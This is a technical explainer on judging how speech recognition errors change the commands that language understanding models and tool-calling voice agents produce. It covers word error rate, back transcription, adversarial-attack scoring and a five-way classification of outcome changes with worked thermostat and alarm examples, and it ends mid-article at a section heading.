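# Robustness criteria for language understanding models under speech recognition errors

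## How a spoken request becomes a machine action, and where recognition errors enter

Voice assistants and voice agents carry out spoken requests, such as setting a thermostat, starting a timer or rescheduling a delivery. In most, a speech recogniser turns the audio into text, and a language understanding model turns the text into a command. When the recogniser gets a word wrong, the understanding model receives a sentence the user didn't say. Robustness criteria are rules for judging, one utterance at a time, how such errors affect the command. They compare the commands the model produces from the correct text and the misrecognised text, both with each other and with the command the user's words called for.

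Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns audio into text, and a natural language understanding (NLU) model turns that text into a structured command. This arrangement is called a cascade because each component works only on the output of the one before it. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the language models inside voice agents, describes the cascade as the usual design in production, with a speech synthesiser at the end to voice the reply. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cascade leaves a transcript engineers can inspect when something fails. But a cascade also passes recognition errors on to later components, which is one reason some developers prefer models that process audio directly, without a transcript.

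### One request, from speech to command

*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026), a study of how single wrong words affect voice agents, gives the example request "Set the temperature to 22". When the user says this, the recogniser returns a line of text, ideally the same five words. The NLU model takes that text and returns a command that a program can execute.

In the older form, still common in assistants, the command has three parts: the domain (the topic area of the request), the intent (the action the user wants) and the slots (the named values the action needs). *Center for Artificial Intelligence Challenge on Conversational AI Correctness* (Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, 2023), a report on a competition for NLU models that withstand recognition errors, gives a longer thermostat request as an example: "adjust the temperature to 82 degrees fahrenheit on my reception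 room thermostat". Its domain is `Airconditioner` and its intent is `SetTemperatureToValueOnDevice`. It has two slots, `device_name`, holding "reception room", and `value`, holding "82 degrees fahrenheit". The shorter request would have the domain `Airconditioner`, an intent such as `SetTemperature`, and one slot, `value`, holding 22. It would have no device slot because the user named no device.

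Real products work from a fixed list of intents, each with its own slots. Home Assistant's *Built-in intents*, from the documentation of a home-automation system, includes `HassStartTimer`, with slots for hours, minutes and seconds, and `HassSetVolume`, which requires a volume level from 0 to 100. (The word "domain" has another meaning in that system: it is the type of device, such as a light.)

A downstream module, meaning any component that acts on the NLU model's result, still has to execute the command. For a thermostat, Home Assistant's *Set thermostat target temperature* gives the action as `climate.set_temperature`, which takes a target, such as the living-room thermostat, and a temperature. The module puts the 22 from the slot into the temperature field. If the slot held 32, the module would enter that instead, because it has no audio to check the number against.

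Recent voice agents replace the NLU model with a large language model, which issues commands as tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a tool is functionality that an application makes available to the model, and a tool call is a response containing a function name and arguments in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model returns a call. The application, not the model, then runs the code for that call and sends back the result. The model then returns either a reply for the user or further calls.

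Wang and colleagues write the tool call for the example as `set_temp(22)`. The function name corresponds to the intent and the argument to the slot. Nothing in the call corresponds directly to the domain, although developers can group tools into namespaces such as billing or shipping, according to OpenAI's guide, which comes close. The two forms overlap in Home Assistant, where language models control a house through intents and each call arrives as a tool name plus tool arguments. For testing, "outcome" can cover both forms. It means the whole structured result that the model returns for one utterance, at whatever level the test examines (domain, intent, slots or tool call). A decision to call no tool is also an outcome.

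Whether a test catches a recognition error depends on which part of the command it checks. If the agent returns `set_temp(32)` with the wrong temperature, a test that checks only the function name will still pass it. *Audio2Tool* (2026), a benchmark for tool calling from speech, reports both tool accuracy, which checks only the name, and exact match, which also checks the arguments. Mishra and colleagues describe a similar error on a courier's phone line, where one garbled digit in a tracking number leads the agent to call the right function about the wrong parcel. In the competition that Kubis and colleagues ran, the organisers' baseline model got the domain right for 98.0% of utterances, the intent for 94.5%, and the complete command, including every slot, for only 68.2%. Anyone who reports accuracy on spoken requests therefore has to say which part of the command they checked.

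### Counting wrong words

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). To compute it, align the recogniser's text with a correct transcript and count the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). Then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a user says "set the temperature to 22", which has five words. If the recogniser returns either "set a temperature to 22" or "set the temperature to 32", it has substituted one word, so the word error rate (WER) is 1/5, or 20%. A competent model still produces `set_temp(22)` from the first text, but it produces `set_temp(32)` from the second, which sets the temperature ten degrees higher than the user asked.

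WER can be higher for a transcript that preserves the user's meaning than for one that changes it. If the recogniser spells the number out and returns "set the temperature to twenty two", the transcript means exactly what the user said. Wang and colleagues lower-case the text and strip punctuation before counting errors, but they do not convert number words to digits. By those rules, this transcript has one substitution and one insertion, for a WER of 40%, twice that of the transcript that overheats the room.

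(For a whole test set, the usual figure is corpus WER, which divides all the errors by all the words. Averaging the rate of each utterance gives a different number. One error in a five-word request plus none in a fifteen-word request makes a corpus WER of 5%, while the average of the two rates is 10%.)

Wang and colleagues tested whether the contrast between "the" and "22" holds beyond the one example. They altered the correct transcripts of 210 requests, one word or phrase at a time, and compared changes to function words (such as "the") with changes to numbers in the same request, keeping the number and kind of edits the same. Edits to function words lowered the rate at which the agent produced the right action by 2.9 percentage points, and edits to numbers lowered it by 21.9. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the researchers chose the edits, so the exact sizes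 may not carry over to a large commercial model that receives transcripts from a live recogniser. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed a similar gap, with losses of 3.3 and 19.0 points.

Weaker evidence suggests that the same thing happens when comparing whole recognisers. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*, had one language model write questions about a correct transcript. A second answered them twice, once from the correct transcript and once from the recogniser's version, and a third judged whether the two answers meant the same. The answer error rate is the share of questions whose answers differed. On 250 utterances of read English, the large version of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 had a lower WER than the large version of Whisper (2.76% against 4.41%) but a slightly higher answer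 error rate (26.43% against 25.40%). A one-point difference on a sample that size does not make wav2vec 2.0 the worse choice. Some of the measure is also probably noise from the language models, since a quarter of the answers differed even though the transcripts were nearly perfect. Still, wav2vec 2.0 made over a third fewer word errors than Whisper, with no visible improvement in what a reader could learn from the transcript.

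WER is a fair description of a recogniser's text, but it treats every word alike, and some words matter more to a command than others. Determining whether an NLU model withstands recognition errors requires running the model and examining its outcomes.

### The five recorded values

*Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding* (Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, 2023) proposes that such a test record two texts and three outcomes for every utterance s. The table shows them for the thermostat request under each of the two recognition errors, assuming the model handles the correct text properly.

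| Value | Meaning | "the" becomes "a" | "22" becomes "32" |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(s) | Reference text: what the user said, written correctly | set the temperature to 22 | set the temperature to 22 |
| h(s) | Recognised text: what the recogniser produced | set a temperature to 22 | set the temperature to 32 |
| e(s) | Expected outcome: the annotated correct outcome for the reference text | `set_temp(22)` | `set_temp(22)` |
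| b(s) | Outcome before: the model's outcome for the reference text | `set_temp(22)` | `set_temp(22)` |
| a(s) | Outcome after: the model's outcome for the recognised text | `set_temp(22)` | `set_temp(32)` |

The expected outcome in the last column stays at 22 because e(s) depends on what the user said. A model that reads "set the temperature to 32" and returns `set_temp(32)` has interpreted the text correctly, but its output still doesn't match the user's request. Wang and colleagues adopt the same rule, reasoning that a recognition error doesn't change what the user asked for.

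The table shows identical values for e(s) and b(s), but they come from different sources. People wrote e(s) when they annotated the dataset. The model produced b(s), which can be wrong even when the sentence is clean.

Many evaluations already collect most of this data. The *Audio2Tool* benchmark, for example, runs its text models on Whisper transcripts and on the true text of each query to isolate the effect of recognition errors. Those two runs yield a(s) and b(s). The difference between the average scores measures the overall damage, while the five values also show which utterances changed and what they changed into.

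Most datasets for NLU models hold only text and annotations, with no recordings, so r(s) and e(s) are there from the start and h(s) is missing. Kubis and colleagues supply it by back transcription, which has three steps:

1. A text-to-speech model reads the reference text r(s) aloud.
2. A recogniser transcribes that synthetic speech, which gives the recognised text h(s).
3. The NLU model processes both texts and returns b(s) for the reference text and a(s) for the recognised one.

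The method is attractive because it requires no new recordings or annotation, provided that synthetic speech causes roughly the same recognition errors as human speech. Sometimes the recogniser returns the reference text word for word, in which case the utterance provides no information about robustness. Otherwise, the differences range from trivial to awkward. Among the most frequent that Kubis and colleagues found were "10" for "ten", "mail" for "email", and "ollie" for the name "olly".

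### Staying correct and staying the same

People who call a model robust to recognition errors may mean that it returns the right outcome even from the recognised text (a(s) = e(s)), or that the recognition error doesn't change its outcome (a(s) = b(s)).

The distinction makes no difference for the thermostat request. The model was right about the reference text, so b(s) and e(s) are equal, and any outcome that matches one matches the other. The two meanings can give different results only when the model is wrong about the reference text. Suppose a poorer model responds to "set the temperature to 22" with `get_temp()`, a call that reads the temperature without changing it. If it also returns `get_temp()` for "set a temperature to 22", its outcome is unchanged but wrong both times. If the "a" instead causes it to return `set_temp(22)`, its outcome has changed and is now correct.

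When Wang and colleagues gave their main agent the reference text of 594 requests, it chose the right action for 489. For each of the other 105, nearly 18%, a test for correctness and a test for sameness could give different results. This share depends on the model and the dataset, and would presumably be smaller for a stronger model.

Researchers disagree on whether to judge a model's output by its correctness or by its agreement with the model's own earlier output. Wang and colleagues score correctness and reject agreement as a standard because the earlier output may be wrong. The answer error rate of Pulikodan and colleagues compares two sets of answers with each other, so two identical wrong answers count as a success. Kubis and colleagues make both comparisons for every utterance. Their criteria differ in how they combine the two, particularly in how they treat a model whose outcome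 was wrong before the recognition error and is different after it.

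## What adversarial misclassification counts and what it leaves out

The usual robustness tests for text models come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The tests begin with inputs that the model handles correctly, so they do not record what happens to an answer that was wrong from the start.

### How an attack on text works and how researchers score it

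In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier for film reviews labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. With "spotless" in place of "perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence, although the meaning had not changed.

TextAttack, an open-source library for running such tests, builds every attack from four parts. A goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, for instance by changing the label. Constraints rule out altered texts that differ too much from the original in grammar or meaning. A transformation produces candidate changes, such as synonym swaps, and a search method chooses among them by querying the model.

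TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of the library's documentation, reports an attack on 200 film reviews. The model had already mislabelled 43 of them, so the software skipped those and attacked the other 157. It found an altered text that fooled the model for 128 reviews and failed to find one for 29. Two scores follow:

attack success rate = 128 / 157 = 81.5%

accuracy under attack = 29 / 200 = 14.5%

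Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model labels correctly both before and under attack. (Papers often shorten attack success rate to ASR, which is also the abbreviation for automatic speech recognition.) Names for these scores vary. The *Glossary* in the documentation for HEART, another robustness toolkit, uses "robust accuracy" for a score over all samples and "adversarial accuracy" for a score over only the samples that the model labeled correctly before the attack. For the film reviews, robust accuracy would be 14.5% and adversarial accuracy would be 18.5%.

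Neither score measures how the 43 mislabelled reviews respond to a changed word. This matters little for film reviews, because with only two labels a wrong label can change only to the right one. But the command dataset on which Kubis and colleagues tested their method has 60 intents, so a wrong intent can change to any of 58 other wrong ones, even without counting changes to the slots.

### Four premises

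Anyone who takes these scores as a full account of robustness to recognition errors has to accept four premises:

1. Harm comes only from a right answer turning wrong.
2. An answer that is already wrong cannot get worse.
3. The inputs that a search finds represent the inputs that matter.
4. The altered text keeps the meaning of the original.

All four have something to be said for them, and all four run into trouble when the alteration comes from a speech recogniser.

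### Changes that do not turn a right answer wrong

Counting only right answers that turn wrong separates the effect of the alteration from the model's ordinary mistakes. If a model misclassifies the clean text, the error already lowers its accuracy, and counting that utterance against its robustness too could penalise it twice. Researchers who study updates to language models use the same convention. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines a "negative flip" as an answer that was correct under the old version of a model and incorrect under the new one, and computes the negative flip rate only over answers that the old version got right.

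But people also rely on a system being consistent. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured how often small changes to an image altered a classifier's prediction, regardless of the correct label. They reasoned that erratic predictions undermine users' trust. Similarly, if an assistant responds differently to the same request when typed and when spoken, the user can't predict what it will do, even if the spoken version produces the right action. For such assistants, Kubis and colleagues consider it reasonable to penalise even a change from a wrong answer to a right one.

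It would be strange to call that change harmful in every system, since the user gets what they asked for. The consistency objection shows only that some developers need to know about changes that the usual scores omit.

The premise that a wrong answer cannot get worse is true by definition if the only measure is accuracy, because exchanging one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy where it was. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, a study of language model updates, cite earlier work that set the cost of such an exchange at zero. They disagree, on the grounds that users may have learned to work around a model's familiar mistakes and will be dissatisfied when the mistakes change. Their extended negative flip compares two versions of a model on the same input. For one model on two texts, the equivalent rule counts an utterance when

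a(s) ≠ e(s) and a(s) ≠ b(s)

An adversarial misclassification occurs when the outcome after the recognition error is wrong and differs from the outcome before it. This includes right answers that become wrong and wrong answers that become different wrong answers.

The argument about users is plausible but applies only partly to speech. A user can learn to work around a mistake that recurs, but a recognition error may appear in one attempt at a request and not in the next. The argument is stronger for downstream modules, because a programmer may have written a rule that repairs one common wrong outcome, and that rule will miss a different one.

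Wrong commands also differ in their effects. For example, the poor thermostat model returns `get_temp()` when the user asks for 22 degrees. If the recogniser turns "22" into "32" and the model then returns `set_temp(32)`, both commands are wrong, but only the second heats the room. An attack in the TextAttack style would skip this request because the model's original output was already wrong.

A test that skips requests the model gets wrong on clean text will miss some changes in outcome, and how many depends on the model. In 2023 experiments by Kubis and colleagues, changes from one wrong outcome to another made up to 30% of all changed outcomes, and changes from wrong to right made up to 10%. Those models are old now, and a model that makes fewer mistakes on clean text has fewer wrong answers that can change.

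### Deliberate attackers and ordinary noise

Searching for the worst input is the right test against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one input that works and will use it however rarely it would occur by chance. This applies to voice systems too. Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, mention research in which attackers hid commands in voice input.

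A speech recogniser that mishears a word in a noisy kitchen is not choosing the word that will do the most damage. How often each error occurs then matters, along with whether the model fails on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich draw this distinction for images. Adversarial robustness, as they describe it, is a model's performance under the worst small change tailored to that model. Corruption robustness is its average performance over a set of corruptions, with each one weighted by its approximate frequency in the real world:

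corruption robustness = E over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Adversarial misclassification counts whether any recognition error in the search makes a model fail on a request, but leaves out how often that error occurs. Suppose model A fails on a request only under an error that occurs one time in ten, and model B fails only under a different error that occurs one time in a thousand. A search that can try both errors will find a failure in both models, so the request will count equally against each, although in use model A will fail on it a hundred times as often.

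There is a serious argument that the two kinds of test measure much the same thing. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied image classifiers under Gaussian noise, which shifts the value of every pixel by a small random amount. For a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, the failure rate under noise fixes the distance d from a clean image to the nearest image that the model gets wrong:

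d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model fails on a share μ of noisy images, the nearest error lies at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%, that distance is about 0.23. For images with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy image lies at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. A 1% failure rate under random noise therefore implies that a deliberate search can find an error more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy image. Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks came close to this relationship, and that training a model against attacks also made it more resistant to noise.

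Ford and colleagues' result depends on a geometry that text does not have, so it does not justify substituting a search for adversarial texts for a sample of recognition errors. Pixel values vary continuously, and the noise in their study spreads evenly in all directions around an image, whereas words are discrete and a recogniser's mistakes depend on how words sound. A synonym attack may replace "perfect" with "spotless", which hardly anyone would mishear, while its constraints on meaning are designed to exclude replacing "22" with "32", a mistake a recogniser could plausibly make. Ford and colleagues also assume that a corrupted image keeps its correct label, which corresponds to the premise that an adversarial change preserves a text's meaning.

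Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that speech recognition research concentrated on street noise, background chatter and wind more than on adversarial audio, because the common disturbances were always present and still unsolved. Severity matters as well as frequency, since a rare error that unlocks a front door may deserve more attention than a common one that plays the wrong song. But a developer can't weigh the two errors without knowing how often each occurs, and an attack success rate doesn't measure that.

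### Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack on text normally has to preserve meaning because otherwise a changed answer may not be a mistake. If the alteration leaves the meaning alone, the original annotation usually still applies, and a tester can score thousands of altered texts without annotating any of them again. (There are exceptions. A model that sorts passages into modern and early modern English ought to change its answer when "why" becomes "wherefore".)

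Automatic constraints have often failed to prevent changes of meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that altered texts preserved the meaning of the originals. They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. Texts from two well-known synonym attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One attack changed a review's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" to "baffling". The classifier switched from positive to negative, but many readers would also have judged the altered review negative.

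Tightening the limits on how much one attack could change a sentence's meaning, and adding a grammar check, cut its success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the weakness the attack seemed to expose therefore came from loose constraints. TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing published attacks directly, because a higher success rate may reflect a better search or just looser constraints. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate, which counts only altered sentences that human annotators judge to have kept their meaning.

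Stricter constraints on meaning fix the test for attacks but would make a test for recognition errors less useful, because recognition errors can change the meaning of what was said. Errors that change a number or a name are among those that matter most in a command. If a user says "set the temperature to 22" and the recogniser outputs "set the temperature to 32", filtering out texts with a different meaning would remove this error from the test, although the user still wants 22 degrees.

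### Where two earlier studies drew the line

Before Kubis and colleagues proposed their criteria, other researchers had adapted adversarial testing to models that turn sentences into commands or queries. Two of these studies show how much the result depends on the choice of sentences. Both altered written text and used no speech recogniser, and the models they tested are long out of date.

Einolghozati and colleagues worked with requests about weather and alarms. They paraphrased the test sentences automatically, mainly by translating them into Czech or Spanish and back, and kept only paraphrases for which their base model predicted a different intent than for the original. Two people then relabeled each remaining sentence, with a third to settle disagreements, and removed sentences that were meaningless or ambiguous. Relabeling was necessary because the model was sometimes right to predict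 a different intent. "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" may pass for paraphrases, but the dataset treats them as different intents.

The base model got the intent and every slot right for 87.1% of the original test sentences and for an average of 29.2% of the paraphrases. The researchers had selected only paraphrases that changed the model's predicted intent, so the second figure does not estimate how often paraphrasing breaks the model. This selection excluded paraphrases that changed only the model's answer for a slot, such as the time of an alarm. It could include paraphrases that corrected a wrong original answer. The researchers reported that this rarely happened, but they gave no count, and their accuracy score doesn't separate such cases from the rest.

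*On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies semantic parsers, which translate a sentence into a logical form, a formal query that a program can run against a database. It defines an adversarial example as an altered sentence that has exactly the same meaning as the original, according to human judges, but that the parser gets wrong. Three crowd workers compared each sentence from the riskier kinds of alteration with its original, and the researchers kept it if at least two found no change in meaning. That left 83% of the sentences with substituted content words, 82% of those translated into another language and back, and 61% of those with reordered words.

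Huang and colleagues excluded alterations that change a sentence's meaning. They argued that a parser makes no error if it returns a different logical form that fits the new sentence, so adversarial examples of that kind are "not well defined". This is sound when the altered text is the only basis for judging the parser's output. With a recognition error, the speaker's request still determines the correct outcome, even when the text has come to mean something else.

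They also reported two accuracy scores that cover different sets of altered sentences. Perturbation accuracy is the share of all altered sentences that the parser gets right. Robust accuracy uses only the altered sentences whose originals the parser had got right. On a set of flight-booking questions, the two scores rank three parsers differently:

| Parser | Perturbation accuracy | Robust accuracy |
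|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 60.55% | 81.29% |
| Coarse2Fine | 71.79% | 82.27% |
| TranX | 64.89% | 83.06% |

Coarse2Fine leads by almost seven points on perturbation accuracy but trails TranX slightly on robust accuracy. Much of its lead came from parsing more of the original sentences correctly, an advantage that robust accuracy removes. When a parser got the original sentence wrong, perturbation accuracy still gives it credit for getting the altered version right. If the parser gets both versions wrong, the score is the same whether it repeated its first answer or produced a new one.

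## The ways a recognition error can change a model's answer

To tell a repeated wrong answer from a new one, Kubis and colleagues compare the outcomes before and after the recognition error, b(s) and a(s), with each other as well as with the expected outcome, e(s). They define three kinds of change, written C→I, I→I and I→C, where C stands for correct and I for incorrect. Adding the two cases in which the outcome stays the same gives five:

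| Case | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unchanged correct | b(s) = e(s) and a(s) = e(s) |
| C→I | b(s) = e(s) and a(s) ≠ e(s) |
| I→C | b(s) ≠ e(s) and a(s) = e(s) |
| I→I | b(s) ≠ e(s), a(s) ≠ e(s) and a(s) ≠ b(s) |
| Unchanged wrong | b(s) ≠ e(s) and a(s) = b(s) |

Every utterance falls into exactly one of these categories. If b(s) and a(s) both equal e(s), they also equal each other, so the outcome is unchanged and correct. If only one equals e(s), the outcomes differ, and the case is C→I or I→C. If neither does, the case is unchanged wrong when b(s) and a(s) are equal and I→I when they differ.

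These five cases cover every possibility only if each utterance has a single correct outcome. Suppose a user says "wake me in an hour" and the annotators accept either a 60-minute timer or an alarm at the right time. A recognition error could then switch the model from one correct outcome to the other, which would be a sixth case. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that the same can happen when a developer replaces one version of a model with another. A tester who wants to keep five cases can treat all accepted outcomes as one, but will then miss any switch between them.

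### When two outcomes count as the same

The comparison is easy for a domain or an intent because the outcome is one label from a fixed list. Two outcomes are the same if their labels are identical.

Slots are harder to classify because an utterance can have several. The strict rule compares whole sets of slot names and values, so one wrong, missing or extra slot makes the set incorrect. If a request has three slots and the model fills one correctly before the recognition error and two correctly after it, the strict rule classifies the change as I→I (incorrect before and after), although the answer has improved. Kubis and colleagues suspect that this rule is too restrictive for slots, and they leave a finer measure to later work.

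One alternative is to compare the slots one by one. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) does something similar for models that output graphs, counting changes over either whole graphs or parts of them. For a voice command, this approach would record when one slot goes from correct to incorrect while another goes from incorrect to correct. A developer would learn which slots are fragile, but would still need the strict rule to count the fully correct commands.

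Scoring also needs a rule for when two argument values are equivalent. Recognisers often write "10" where the reference text has "ten". If the model copies an alarm time straight from the text, a literal comparison records C→I even though the alarm will ring at the right time. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues convert tool calls to a standard form and fix the rule for equivalence before scoring. This works for numbers and dates, but less well for arguments such as the text of a message, which a language model can word in many acceptable ways.

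### Which changes do harm

The clearest case is C→I, where the model chooses the right action from a correct transcript but the wrong one from the recogniser's transcript. Kubis and colleagues always count this against the model. The user also gets the wrong action when the model makes the same mistake on both transcripts, but then the recogniser is not the cause.

The argument over I→I depends on what happens after the NLU model returns its outcome. Suppose a user says "wake me at seven tomorrow". The expected intent is `SetAlarm`, but the model always returns `SetReminder` for this sentence, with a time and no message. Because reminders without a message are nearly always meant as alarms, a programmer has written a rule that converts them. The alarm therefore rings at seven, and the user doesn't notice the model's error.

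The recogniser transcribes "wake" as "week", and the model returns `QueryCalendar`. The rule checks only for reminders, so it does not fire. The assistant reads out tomorrow's appointments and sets no alarm.

At the level of the NLU model, this is one wrong intent in place of another, and accuracy is the same as before. At the level of the whole assistant, a working request has failed. If d stands for the downstream rule, then

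d(b(s)) = e(s) and d(a(s)) ≠ e(s)

which is the definition of C→I, applied one step later. The opposite can happen too. If the model had returned `QueryCalendar` for the correct text and `SetReminder` for the misheard one, the rule would have rescued the request. And if no rule repairs either outcome, the user gets the wrong action both times. An I→I change can therefore be harmful, helpful or neutral, and the NLU model's output alone cannot settle which.

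A change from one incorrect answer to another (I→I) can also do harm when there is no repair rule. For example, a recognition error changed the poorly performing thermostat model's output from `get_temp()` to `set_temp(32)`, which heated the room.

An I→C change (incorrect to correct) usually helps a user who only speaks to the assistant, but it is a problem if the assistant should treat typed and spoken requests alike. Suppose a user types "add ten eggs to my shopping list", and the model returns an item called "ten eggs" with no quantity. When the same user says the sentence, the recogniser transcribes "ten" as "10", and the model correctly returns the item "eggs" with a quantity of 10. A developer who hears about the difference and types the sentence to investigate will see only the incorrect result.

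It makes sense to report such a case, and a penalty on I→C is useful for finding inconsistencies, but optimising for that penalty is risky. A second model that returned "ten eggs" both times would avoid the penalty, although it serves the speaking user worse. The first model's fault is in how it handles the typed sentence, and a developer should fix it there.

Another reason not to take full credit for I→C is that the correct outcome depends on the recogniser departing from the reference text. If a new version of the recogniser starts writing "ten", the transcript will match the reference exactly and the spoken request will fail too.

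### Evidence of harm further down

Kubis and colleagues argue that I→I changes can damage downstream modules, and note that industry systems commonly process an NLU model's results further, but they do not measure the damage. Evidence from other systems shows that such damage happens, but gives little indication of how often it happens in a voice assistant.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) explains why improving one component of a system built from several machine learning components need not improve the whole. Developers sometimes tune a later component to suppress an earlier one's mistakes. When the earlier component then produces correct output, the later one is still set up for incorrect input. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that improving one model in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images made the models after it perform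 worse, even after retraining. This supports the worry about I→C more directly than the one about I→I, but in both cases the later component depends on the earlier one's particular mistakes.

Other measurements appear more reassuring. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines systems in which a search component finds passages and a language model, called the reader, answers a question from them. It replaces an older search method with each of three newer ones, then looks at questions for which the old method had found supporting text among its top ten passages and the new one had not. The reader's answer changed from right to wrong on only 15% to 21% of these questions, compared with 1% to 7% in control samples of the same size.

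However, the reader had already answered about four in five of those questions incorrectly with the old passages. That leaves 24, 35 and 20 questions for the three newer methods that the reader had answered correctly, and losing the supporting passage made its answer wrong for 24, 33 and 19 of them.

The changes in that study correspond to C→I in the search component. An I→I change can do comparable damage only if the assistant had been working despite a wrong NLU outcome, as in the alarm example. How often that happens depends on how many wrong outcomes the downstream modules repair, and none of these studies measured it for speech. A developer with access to those modules can measure it by running them on both b(s) and a(s) and comparing the final actions. Without that access, the developer can still treat the number of I→I changes as a warning that something downstream might break.

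### How often each change occurred in one experiment

Kubis and colleagues counted the changes on the 2,974 utterances in the English test set of MASSIVE, a collection of virtual assistant requests with 18 domains, 60 intents and 55 slots. They trained separate models for domains, intents and slots to see the effect on each task by itself. All three started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model commonly used for such tasks at the time. On the reference texts, the domain model was 92% accurate and the intent model 88%.

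For back transcription, they used two speech synthesisers, FastSpeech 2 and Tacotron 2, and the recogniser Whisper. The changes were as follows, with each share calculated from the counts:

| Model | Synthesiser | C→I | I→I | I→C | I→I as share of changes | I→C as share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | FastSpeech | 133 | 14 | 16 | 9% | 10% |
| Intent | FastSpeech | 176 | 36 | 16 | 16% | 7% |
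| Slots | FastSpeech | 507 | 227 | 26 | 30% | 3% |
| Domain | Tacotron | 104 | 19 | 10 | 14% | 8% |
| Intent | Tacotron | 134 | 37 | 17 | 20% | 9% |
| Slots | Tacotron | 509 | 233 | 26 | 30% | 3% |

Most changes made a correct outcome wrong, as expected from models that were mostly right to begin with. The share of I→I changes was largest for slots, where there are many ways to be wrong. Accuracy alone understates how many outcomes changed. For the intent model with FastSpeech, 228 outcomes changed, but 176 correct outcomes were lost and 16 gained, a net loss of 160.

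The share of each type of change does not seem to depend much on the recogniser. When Kubis and colleagues repeated the experiment with wav2vec 2.0 in place of Whisper, the number of changes doubled or tripled, but I→I still made up 9% to 26% of them and I→C 2% to 7%.

Kubis and colleagues report a single count for all unchanged outcomes, which combines right ones, wrong ones and utterances that the recogniser transcribed perfectly. Their published scores contain enough information to separate these. For the intent model with FastSpeech, 80.17% of outcomes stayed the same among utterances whose text had changed. The 228 changes are the remaining 19.83%, so the recogniser must have altered 1,150 texts. A similar calculation shows that the model had been right about 1,025 of them before the alteration. Repeating this for the other two models gives all five cases for the 1,150 altered texts:

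| Model | Unchanged correct | C→I | I→I | I→C | Unchanged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 939 | 133 | 14 | 16 | 48 |
| Intent | 849 | 176 | 36 | 16 | 73 |
| Slots | 341 | 507 | 227 | 26 | 49 |

Wrong outcomes are less stable than right ones. Recognition errors changed 52 of the intent model's 125 wrong outcomes (42%), but only 17% of its right ones. For slots, 84% of wrong outcomes and 60% of right ones changed.

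*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in language models compressed by storing their weights with less precision. On a multiple-choice exam, one large model changed 13.2% of its wrong answers after compression and 5.0% of its right ones. The paper attributes this to the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options. In that model the gap averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, so a small disturbance could more easily swap the top two options when the answer was wrong.

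The same explanation may hold for recognition errors, but a simpler one is possible. An unusual name can confuse the NLU model even in a correct transcript, and can also be hard for the recogniser to transcribe. The utterances with wrong outcomes would then also have the worst recognition errors, and their outcomes would change more often for that reason alone.

### Four cells instead of five cases

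Wang and colleagues sort their results more coarsely. They mark each call as correct or incorrect, once for the reference text and once for the altered text, which gives four categories. A "preserved success" is correct both times. A "harmed pair" goes from correct to incorrect, the same as C→I, and a "rescued pair" goes from incorrect to correct, the same as I→C. A "persistent failure" is incorrect both times, even if the two calls differ.

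The four-cell table therefore counts I→I, a change from one wrong answer to another, as persistent failure. In the data from Kubis and colleagues, that cell would hold 109 utterances for the intent model with FastSpeech, and the wrong intent changed in 36 of them. For slots it would hold 276, of which 227 changed. A reader who saw only the four cells might think the recognition error had made no difference to any of these.

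Wang and colleagues reject the agent's earlier call as a standard because it may be wrong. They also do not count persistent failures as new harm, since the agent would have failed even without the recognition error. Both points are sound for their purpose of finding out what kinds of misheard words make an agent take the wrong action.

Neither point is an objection to recording I→I. In the five cases, e(s) determines whether an outcome is correct and b(s) determines only whether it changed, so a(s) is never mistakenly called correct because it agrees with b(s). A tester who has kept the results of both calls can split I→I with one extra comparison, between a(s) and b(s), without changing the other three cells.

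There are two practical reasons to leave the split out. If the calls contain free text, many apparent changes will only be differences in wording. A language model may also return different calls for the same text on different runs, and this variation would look like an effect of the recogniser. Wang and colleagues used settings intended to prevent it, and ran 50 of their requests three times each to check whether any remained. A test that reports I→I needs a similar check, because an unstable agent could produce I→I changes from two identical transcripts.

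### Changes between versions of a model

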